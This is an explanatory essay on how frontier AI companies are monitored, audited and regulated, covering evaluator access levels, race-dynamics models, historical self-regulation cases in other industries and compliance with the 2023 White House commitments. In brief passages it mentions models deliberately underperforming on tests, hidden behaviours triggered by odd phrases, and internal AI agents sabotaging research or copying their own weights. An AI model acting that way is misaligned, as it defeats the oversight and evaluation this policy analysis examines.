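# Voluntary safety checks by AI companies, and government rules drafted with expert help

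## How AI companies are checked, and why checking is hard

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For most of these models' short history, the companies have decided for themselves which dangers to test for, which outsiders to give access to and how much to publish. Starting in 2023, governments collected public promises from them. California, New York and the European Union also passed laws, and technical experts helped write several of the resulting rules.

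In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort the dangers into four groups: deliberate misuse, such as for cyberattacks or making biological weapons; behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended; theft of the models or tampering with them; and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Theft matters because a trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the original company's safeguards.

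### Monitoring, auditing and reporting

Monitoring means watching models while they train and while people use them. Software screens users' requests, the model's answers and the reasoning it writes out before answering, and staff follow up on alerts. The company does this work, pays for it and sees the results. When it finds a problem, it decides whether to retrain the model, block a user, delay a release or carry on. Many frontier companies have a frontier safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, but they can rewrite it. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a company that is in a hurry to sell it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early.

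An audit is a check of a company's claims against a stated standard, by someone who can see the evidence. Much outside checking falls short of this, because outsiders mostly measure what a model can do or tends to do and seldom verify a particular claim, such as how much computation went into a training run. The outside evaluators include non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Philanthropists and AI companies fund the private ones. The company usually decides what the public may read, through a confidential contract. A bad result does not automatically lead to any action. Developers did fix faults that the British and American government institutes found before release, but a private evaluator cannot stop a release and depends on the company's goodwill for access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues want much more auditing.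 Several of them work for organisations that would carry it out, so they may have an interest in the proposal, though their account of present practice is unflattering to evaluators as well as companies.

An AI company may report on its models by publishing a system card (a document on a new model's tests and risks), a fuller risk report, or an incident report when something has gone wrong. It writes these at its own expense, for the public, its customers or a regulator. Outsiders can rarely tell what a report leaves out, so where no law applies, a poor report usually brings only some bad press. A frank report can bring bad press too. A legal duty to report changes this only if a regulator can discover omissions and punish them.

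Monitoring, reporting and outside checking need to be distinguished because a company can do one well and another badly. It may monitor its models closely but publish little, or publish a long report that nobody outside the company has checked.

### What an evaluator can see

At the lowest level of access, called black-box, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads the answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes some useful extras in this level, such as a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Without that version, an evaluator can mistake a refusal for an inability. Even with it, evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so the result depends on their skill, and they will probably miss a hidden behaviour that only one odd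 phrase triggers.

Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, evaluators can also train the model further on their own data, which may bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed. This gives a better estimate of the worst case. Evaluators still lack a full view of the model's internal activity, which would help to show whether it is deliberately underperforming on a test.

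An evaluator with white-box access can inspect and alter everything inside a model. On openly published models, this has exposed harmful behaviour that questioning missed. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. Even complete access to a model does not show what the company put into the training data, which test results its staff set aside, or whether customers will get the same version.

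To answer those questions, an evaluator needs access to training data, source code, logs, internal test results and records of decisions, which Brundage and colleagues call outside-the-box access. A company can grant this alongside any of the other levels of access. It exposes cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, but the evaluator can still miss whatever the company withholds, including an entire model. To rule that out, someone would have to account for the use of all the company's computing hardware.

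Short deadlines limit evaluators' work as much as restricted access does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving access. A model's word probabilities can reveal its size and design, and an evaluator who works for several rivals may carry know-how between them. Other industries handle similar worries with secure rooms, monitored connections and confidentiality agreements.

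Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the reader must take on trust. A first-level audit takes a few weeks or months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor accepts most of the company's statements and can catch glaring gaps. A second-level audit takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditor reproduces some of the company's tests and interviews staff, and can catch sloppiness. Neither is likely to catch deliberate deception. The third and fourth levels, which would run continuously and cost several million dollars a year, are meant to do that. As of January 2026, the first level was the highest anyone had achieved. Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are loose, but even the highest is small compared with a frontier company's budget, so money alone does not explain why audits are rare.

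### Models used only inside the company

Most outside evaluators get only the access that any user has, so they test a model after its public release. A few get access earlier, though rarely more than a few weeks before launch, and many companies' safety policies also concentrate on tests before release. A crash test can wait until just before a car goes on sale, because the car endangers people only once it is on the road. METR argues that AI differs, because a powerful model can do harm before any customer uses it. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as training produces them. Employees can misuse the model in secret. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can pursue a goal nobody gave it while working on the company's own computers, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its weights elsewhere. A test just before release comes too late to prevent these harms, and a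 model that is never released may never be tested.

Internal tools also tend to have wider permissions than the public product. An audit can therefore correctly find no problems with the public chatbot without covering the riskier internal system. METR still considers tests before release necessary, but it also recommends tests before widespread internal use, forecasts of the next model's capabilities, tighter security for model weights and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

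### Why companies race

Better checks would help only if someone acted on the results, and competition gives each company a reason not to. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or to pace, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The numbers below represent everything a company cares about, including both profit and safety.

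| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

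Suppose a regulator catches a racing company with probability p and imposes a penalty F when it does. The expected payoff from racing is then 4 − pF against a pacing rival and 2 − pF against a racing one. Without the penalty, racing yields 1 more than pacing in both cases, so pacing becomes the better choice once pF is greater than 1. If the regulator catches one racer in ten, the penalty must exceed 10, which is ten times the gain from racing. If it catches every racer but imposes no penalty, pF is zero and both companies still race. Evaluators can raise p, but in a single round that changes nothing unless someone imposes a penalty.

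An earlier model reached a similarly bleak result in a different way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race among any number of teams to build a transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between none and complete. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster. In one case, the largest possible difference in ability matters as much as dropping all precautions, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the formulas give a one-in-two chance of disaster with two teams and four in five with five. If there are two teams and both abilities are known to both, the chance rises from one in two to two in three. The added information increases the risk here because a team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to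 stay ahead.

That finding, which seems to count against openness, depends on the 2013 model's assumption that the teams race only once, with no regulator, so nobody can respond to what they learn. The two-company game need not share this assumption, since real companies release model after model. Suppose the two companies play the game repeatedly, each sees what the other did, and each will pace until the other races and then race ever after. Let d be the weight a company puts on the next round relative to the present one. A company that cheats gains 1 now, by getting 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 in every later round, by getting 2 instead of 3. The later losses add up to d + d² + d³ + ... = d/(1 − d), which is at least 1 when d is 0.5 or more. Two companies that care this much about the future can keep pacing without any law. This isn't guaranteed, because racing for ever is also stable.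 If each expects the other to race, neither gains by slowing down.

The argument also depends on cheating being detected immediately. If a company can race unseen for two rounds before its rival responds, the required weight rises to about 0.71, and with four rounds to about 0.84. So models kept inside a company weaken a pact as well as escaping tests. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same in a richer model, where two firms choose their speed continuously and a disaster would end the profits of both. The paper suggests that embedded evaluators, with continuing access inside a company, could shorten the delay. In its model, firms cannot sustain voluntary pacing at all when the risk of disaster is low. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a danger that falls mainly on the public would do little to slow them.

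People in a laboratory seem to respond to an opponent's racing by racing themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The effect of falling behind, which the title emphasises, was less robust. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the experiment's planned hypotheses had failed. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could affect everyone.

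A third company outside the pact makes pacing harder to sustain. If it races whatever the others do, and its gains cut the reward for joint pacing from 3 to 2.5 while the other payoffs stay the same, the two members must weight the next round at 0.75 or more for the pact to hold. If the reward falls to 2, pacing earns them no more than racing would, and the pact fails however patient they are. The members' threat to race does not deter an outsider that is already racing. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly implies that more companies strengthen the push to race and that restraint by one achieves much less than a rule binding all. In the paper's illustrative calibration, three racing companies pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

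A national law cannot bind a company abroad. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries and finds that it can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the agreement. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up faster each month, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement can last about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The figures are illustrative, but they show why cheap and trustworthy checking matters even to people who mainly want to slow down.

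### Who writes the rules

If voluntary pacing is fragile, someone has to write rules that bind every company, and the companies hold most of the knowledge needed to write them. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry instead of the public. Capture can make rules too weak, or burdensome in a way that suits large firms. For example, a frontier company can easily afford a $500,000 audit, but the expense may keep a start-up out of the market. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warned in 2026 that government intervention might mainly protect established firms. Capture can happen without corruption, because public agencies struggle to match industry salaries, and officials who cannot follow the technical argument end up approving what the company proposes.

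Governments have drawn expert input from independent academics, appointed drafters and the regulated companies. Independent academics have no product to sell, but they often work from public information and may need a company's permission to study its models. Appointed drafters are outside specialists whom a government picks to write the text, so they have more influence over the wording and lobbyists have more reason to seek them out. The companies know their own systems best, but they also have the most to lose. A company's influence on a rule does not prove that the industry has captured the process, since the company can be right that a test is unworkable. A change that lightens the companies' burden is better evidence of capture when the independent experts saw no technical reason for it.

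## What self-policing and expert-written rules did in other industries, 1975–2020

Other industries tried paid auditors, voluntary codes, resident inspectors and rules drafted by scientists long before anyone proposed them for AI. Most of these attempts are hard to judge because nobody knows what would have happened without them. The main exception is a randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

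### Auditors whom the factory pays

From 1996, the Gujarat High Court required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

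Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the board at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
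- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To find out how honest ordinary audits were, the researchers also sent the re-checkers to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checkers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with about a fifth of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

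The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from a better choice of auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution readings were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Almost all of the drop came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. In the terms of the two-company game,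 better audits raised the chance of detection for every plant, but only the dirtiest faced a penalty large enough to change their behavior.

The reporting result is stronger than the pollution result. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference in pollution, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to about 0.11. The trial also tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Over a longer period, the re-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors. Still, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

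### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, at first had no outside auditors. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that they appear in industries that the public thinks unsafe or untrustworthy. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14 percent of the public had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent in 1980.

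Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices in areas such as emergency planning and waste. They had to keep reducing pollution, but each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

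King and Lenox studied 3,606 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic emissions that factories must file with the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others by this measure. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly.

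Members' slower improvement may not be real. They may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the code helped, but weaker reason to think it did harm. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shielded its members by turning public attention to non-members.

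In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman responded that the association had since changed the programme, citing a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote for the Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal report, the research had directly helped improve Responsible Care. None of this could have happened without the emissions data that the law required companies to publish.

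Some companies do keep promises to police themselves. *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (Government Executive, 2008) describes an earlier study by Toffel and Short of facilities that had made such a promise under a federal Environmental Protection Agency programme. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, and regulators inspected them less. Both effects appeared only at facilities with clean records, and not at those that most needed to improve.

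Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, then studied when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. They found that facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. The second finding seems to clash with King and Lenox's call for sanctions. The two may be compatible, because a company under threat may promise whatever makes the threat go away, while regular inspection makes any promise riskier to break. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace ordinary enforcement.

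### The nuclear operators' institute

Nuclear power is the favourable case for self-policing. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Within weeks, industry executives began planning an organisation to make operators monitor one another, and President Carter's commission on the accident recommended one too. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. One of its leaders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that the industry had confused safety with compliance.

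INPO sends teams, which include staff from other operators, to inspect every plant. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* stated at the time that INPO visited each of 66 sites every two years and that an inspection took five to six weeks.

Some members challenged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) during its first five years, according to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS. Senior executives responded by giving INPO more authority. It can take a bad result to a company's board, and its pressure has led to management changes. A plant's rating also affects its insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up this pressure with its power to close a plant. By 2000, INPO had twice passed its findings to the NRC, which made its own inspections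 and ordered one shutdown.

The operators also had unusual reasons to cooperate. Each knew that another accident anywhere in the country could ruin them all. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so a plant that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to a careless rival. King and Lenox cite this weak competition, the small number of companies, and the regulator in the background to explain why INPO seemed to succeed where Responsible Care had not.

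The evidence for that success is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Every operator joined, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 modelling study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. INPO keeps its reports on plants confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge them. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid to a thin inner lining, damage that both INPO and the NRC's inspectors had missed.

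Newer companies seem less willing to join. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. One of the others told Camacho that it was too early to commit, since the NRC hadn't decided how to oversee small reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC's chair was citing the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to inspect power plants less. Fewer inspections could undo the arrangement, because much of INPO's influence comes from the NRC's backing.

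### Company staff who work for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so for decades it has let selected employees of aircraft makers approve designs on its behalf. Originally the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they reported to it. By the 2010s, when Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the company chose and managed its own.

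The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and as a result the manuals and training for airline pilots left it out. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

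The US House transportation committee published the report of its investigation in 2020. It had obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. So the failure had two sources. Boeing controlled the careers of the people checking its work, and the FAA did not always support its own experts.

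Delegation can still work. Flying became far safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it, and an official advisory committee concluded in January 2020 that the agency should continue. In December 2020, Congress kept the system but gave the FAA a say in who does the work and set penalties for managers who interfere.

### Government examiners inside banks

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, stationed teams of government examiners at the largest banks, where they could question staff and read internal documents all year. These examiners had the continuing access that outside evaluators of AI usually lack, but they failed to prevent the risk-taking that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

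In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim interviewed dozens of employees on the understanding that the results would stay secret. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), he found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often weakened their findings by making them agree on a common position. The examiners also needed the bankers' cooperation to do their jobs. Bloomberg News reported in *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* that many examiners believed avoiding confrontation would help them get it.

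Beim's report, which later became public, described "excessive deference" to the banks. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) quotes the report's account of how it demoralised examiners when a bank complained about them and their superiors did not back them. That headline goes further than Beim's evidence, because his interviews can show that examiners noticed problems and held back, but not that bolder examiners would have averted the crisis. Beim recommended hiring experts who were not afraid to speak up, and encouraging them to do so.

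Close supervision can still be useful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, where supervisors spend more time, with similar banks that ranked lower by size in other districts. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. The study measures the effect of attention and offers little evidence on whether examiners should work inside banks. But its findings suggest that deference limited the benefits of supervision without eliminating them.

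### A private regulator under a government agency

American stockbrokers have their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation funded mostly by fees from its members. Congress first allowed brokers to set up such a body in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in a merger in 2007. In 2026, some people proposed copying both FINRA and resident bank examiners for AI.

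The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) differs from Responsible Care mainly in its legal powers. With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm has to leave that business. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or suspend them and their staff. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. The SEC also inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties, and anyone who loses there can go to court. This arrangement lets the government use the industry's money and expertise while keeping the final decision.

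FINRA's record is mixed. It received warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud several years before the authorities stopped him in 2009, though the SEC was also slow to act. FINRA does publish records that let outsiders criticise it. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used them in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* and found that about 7 percent of advisers had a history of misconduct. Around half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of these found work in the industry again within a year. No comparable industry has a purely public regulator, so nobody can say whether FINRA does better or worse than one would.

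### Rules that scientists wrote for themselves

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried about making germs that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer viruses. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, their colleagues did.

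About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They also recommended postponing the most dangerous experiments. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

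The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then had to turn the Asilomar recommendations into rules. It gave the job to an advisory committee made up mostly of scientists. Other biologists attacked one draft in the summer of 1975 as too lax, and the committee tightened it. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the final guidelines in June, 16 months after the conference. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security and three grades of weakened organism, and banned several kinds of experiment.

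The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, which could lose their grants for breaking them. Other federal agencies adopted them for research they funded. Private companies could ignore them, although many promised to comply. Congress debated bills to cover everyone but never passed one. But in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city.

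Competition tested the rules early. In 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco that was racing others to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientists later said they had destroyed the material and started again with an approved carrier.

The NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. By then, tests suggested that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria could hardly survive in the human gut, and that putting a virus's DNA into bacteria made it less infectious. Nobody had traced any illness to the research. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), gives more weight to pressure from scientists and the young biotechnology industry, who wanted to keep up with competitors. Both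 accounts may be right, but the relaxation alone is not good evidence of regulatory capture, because there were technical reasons for it and the government had added more members of the public to the committee at about the same time.

### Conditions for success, and how AI differs

In a look back at this research for the Tuck School of Business, King wrote that effective programmes have some outside power to discipline members, impartial checks on compliance and a way to revise their rules. The cases here mostly fit that description, and they also suggest that access and expertise achieve little if the checker's career depends on the company or if superiors won't act on bad news. But there are only a handful of cases, and they differ in many ways. INPO, for instance, had few members, weak competition between them and a strong regulator, so it is impossible to tell from its history which of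 these it needed.

There are even fewer frontier AI companies than nuclear operators, which should make them easier to watch. They may also share the operators' fear that one company's accident would hurt them all. But they compete hard for the same customers, so caution puts them at a much greater disadvantage than it did a utility. A small market also makes it harder to copy Gujarat's random assignment of auditors. If only a few organisations can audit a frontier model, and each has only a few possible clients, losing one client would seriously hurt an auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors who need time to learn a client's business may have to stay for more than a year, which gives them longer to grow close to the client.

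The old arrangements were also slow. A frontier company can release several models between INPO's visits to a plant. The biologists paused their most worrying experiments while they decided what to do, and the later tests on bacteria remained useful because the standard laboratory strain stayed much the same. A regulator may learn little about the next AI model from tests on the last one, so it has less reason to relax rules based on past results. The biologists also depended on a public funder that could stop their grants. Frontier companies raise most of their money privately, so a government would need another way to get similar leverage.

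Measurement may be the hardest part of Gujarat's pollution checks to transfer to AI. Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of airborne particles per cubic metre, and a second engineer could return to the same chimney to check the first one's reading. AI has no agreed limit on how deceptive a model may be or how much help it may give with a biological weapon. Two honest evaluators may get different results, and paying them to match each other could lead them to use the same flawed test. Re-checking results and paying evaluators for accuracy would work better for plain factual claims, such as how much computation a training run used, which tests the company ran before release, or who could copy the model's weights.

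## Promises to governments, 2023–2024

Protecting model weights was one of the first promises AI companies made to a government. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed at the White House to eight voluntary commitments. These are public promises that no law requires and that a company can change or drop. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

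### The eight White House commitments

The table summarises the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* and adds what someone without special access to a company could check.

| | Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, using outside experts as well as staff | Only what the company publishes about its tests |
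| 2 | Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Whether the company has joined a forum, but not what it tells the other members |
| 3 | Protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal employees | Almost nothing |
| 4 | Reward outsiders who find and report faults | Whether a reward scheme exists and what it covers |
| 5 | Help people recognise AI-made audio and images (the promise leaves out text) | Whether the company's products add a label or hidden mark |
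| 6 | Publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each major new model | Whether a report appeared, but not what it omits |
| 7 | Do research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | Published research, though the companies promised no particular amount |
| 8 | Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer | Announced projects, again with no promised amount |

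The White House assigned no one to monitor these promises and set no penalty for breaking them. In terms of the two-company game, a company that secretly broke a promise was unlikely to be caught and faced no fine.

Several of the promises also applied to fewer models than they seemed to. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful than any already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not apply to a new model that only matched a rival's. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. This added new models from companies behind the frontier but still excluded models already on sale.

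The companies promised to test their models, but they did not say what they would do about a bad result. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out this gap soon after the announcement. A company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its promise. The companies also did not say how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

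The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text does not specify whose regulations would count, or whether a law on two of the eight subjects would also end the promises on the other six. The commitments outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

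The most thorough check came two years later, when Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team then discussed the rest.

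The average score was 53 percent (Wang and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives 52). OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company had a lasting programme to help the public understand AI's nature, abilities, limits and effects.

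The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those figures count Palantir as zero, but elsewhere in the paper the average is 23 percent because Palantir gets full marks by default as a company that apparently builds no frontier models.

The White House text calls for a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal or leak the weights. Wang and colleagues made this one of three indicators for the commitment, and gave a point to any company that said it ran such a programme for its own models or AI services. Anthropic got the point because its safety policy mentioned one, while OpenAI did not because the researchers found no evidence of one. Nvidia and Salesforce sell insider-threat services to customers, but neither clearly said that it used them to protect its own AI, so neither got the point.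 Anthropic earned a second point for its other security measures and missed the third, so it scored 67 percent on weight security.

Anthropic missed that third point because its policy did not specifically say that only staff who needed access to the weights could have it. Yet the first version of the policy, in September 2023, had promised this in the White House's own words. Small differences in wording can determine whether a company gets a point, and even a full score would not show that the security worked.

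The study's main limit is that it measures disclosure, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did something without disclosing it. Half the companies scored zero on the commitment to a reward scheme, and secrecy is a poor excuse there because such a scheme depends on outsiders knowing about it. Companies have more reason to say little about how to access model weights, but every indicator for weight security was met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible.

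The study also cannot show that a promise caused an action. It has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that did not sign. King and Lenox had both for Responsible Care because companies were required to report their emissions, but no law required similar reports from AI companies.

Some points were also too easy to get. Companies that made no audio or images got all four points for labelling them. In the paper's detailed table, seven of Palantir's 14 points are for kinds of model it does not make.

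The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the September group. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better. That seems plausible, since most of the first group built frontier models and the second included companies like Adobe and Salesforce, which mainly sell other software. But Inflection, which signed in July, scored only 37 percent.

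The gap is even wider between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and the other ten companies (74 percent versus 41 percent). Membership itself earned points on two of the 30 indicators, but that explains at most 7 percentage points of the difference.

Companies' own accounts of their progress need similar caution. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce pointed to a reward scheme that did not clearly cover its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that listed what it had done on each commitment, but readers still had to take its word for it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise and include whether the promise led them to change anything.

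### How a safety framework works

Two months after the first White House promises, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what the company would do if a test found something dangerous. The policy was the first of what are now called frontier safety frameworks. It drew on work by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the evaluator that later became METR.

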